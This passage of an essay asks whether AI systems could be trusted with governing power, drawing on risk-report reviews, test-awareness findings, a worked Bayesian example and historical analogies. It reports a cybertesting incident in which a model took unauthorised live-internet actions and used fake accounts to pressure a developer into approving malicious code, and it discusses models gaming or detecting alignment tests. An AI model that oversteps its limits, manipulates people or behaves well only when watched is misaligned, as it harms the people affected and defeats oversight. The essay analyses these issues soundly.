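Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their makers didn't intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good enough.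 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's main reason for thinking an AI safe is that its capabilities are limited, but those limits would also make it poorly suited to governing. People could rely on this reason less as an AI became more qualified to govern.

The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access to private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned AI that speeds up research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the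 same subject. If a company and an informed reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold, they could also disagree about whether an AI was ready to govern.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that ability is also getting harder to measure. Methods for measuring intentions are even less developed. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for finding out whether powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests.

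The incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet shows how hard it is to interpret good behaviour. UK AISI was testing the model's hacking skills in a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested.

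Models do consider whether they are being tested. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in a test's data can reveal that it is a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

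A model that thinks it may be in a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. It might also suspect a test just as often in ordinary use, in which case its good behaviour would carry over from tests to real work. But that behaviour might not survive a handover of power that nobody could reverse, because the model would no longer have to worry about failing a test.

### What a clean test is worth

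Suppose you think it equally likely that a model is trustworthy and that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. An untrustworthy model that never recognised tests would, let's say, misbehave in 40 percent of them. Ten clean tests would then raise your confidence in the model from 50 to over 99 percent. If an untrustworthy model recognised 96 percent of tests, it would misbehave in only 1.6 percent of them, and the same ten clean tests would raise your confidence only to 54 percent. You would need more than 300 clean tests to be as confident as before. (This borrows the institute's figure for illustration. The institute's figure concerns what a model considered, not whether it was untrustworthy.)

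A failed test is still strong evidence against an AI, since a model aiming to look trustworthy would normally try to pass. Tests can therefore justify keeping an AI out of office more easily than putting one in.

People may be able to justify giving an AI powers they can take back before they can justify giving it independent and permanent ones. If a tribunal's president delegates small appeals to an AI and it turns out to be untrustworthy, she can take the appeals back and another judge can reopen the cases, so modest evidence of its trustworthiness may be enough. An AI with independent and permanent powers could go on doing harm after everyone had realised the mistake, so people would need much better evidence before appointing it. Delegated powers also produce some of that evidence, because the AI would be deciding real cases.

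A power is revocable only if someone could take it back in practice. Rost tells the story of Cincinnatus, who was appointed dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. Roman society expected him to give up power and could have punished him for keeping it. A tribunal that had dismissed all its human judges could not easily take its cases back from an AI, even if the statute allowed it. To keep the AI's power revocable, the state would have to keep training and paying people who could do the work.

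### Nobody verifies human rulers like this

An obvious reply is that human rulers never pass such tests. Nobody can inspect a politician's motives, and candidates always know that an election campaign is a test. Voters have often chosen people who behaved well until they had power. If authority required proof of good character, hardly any government would have authority. Placani's doubts are also about Raz's theory in general, so anyone who uses them against an AI has to apply them to parliaments as well.

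This is a good argument against demanding certainty from an AI. Raz's condition requires only reasonable inquiry, and he thinks the inquiry should be more thorough when the improvement matters more. By that standard, a government that trusts human judges after an interview and a few references shouldn't refuse to let an AI decide small appeals just because nobody can prove that its motives are good. If it did refuse, claimants who would have received better rulings from the AI could fairly complain.

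This argument is weaker for giving an AI powers that people can't take back. We know a lot about how human officials behave, including how they go wrong, because there have been so many. A corrupt judge needs other people to carry out her orders and will eventually retire. A fault in an AI could affect every copy at once, and might be of a kind nobody has seen before.

Constitutions also guard against voters choosing badly. They limit terms, let courts overturn decisions and provide ways to remove officials, because nobody can verify a ruler's character in advance. Refusing to give an AI irrevocable power would hold it to the same standard as human rulers.
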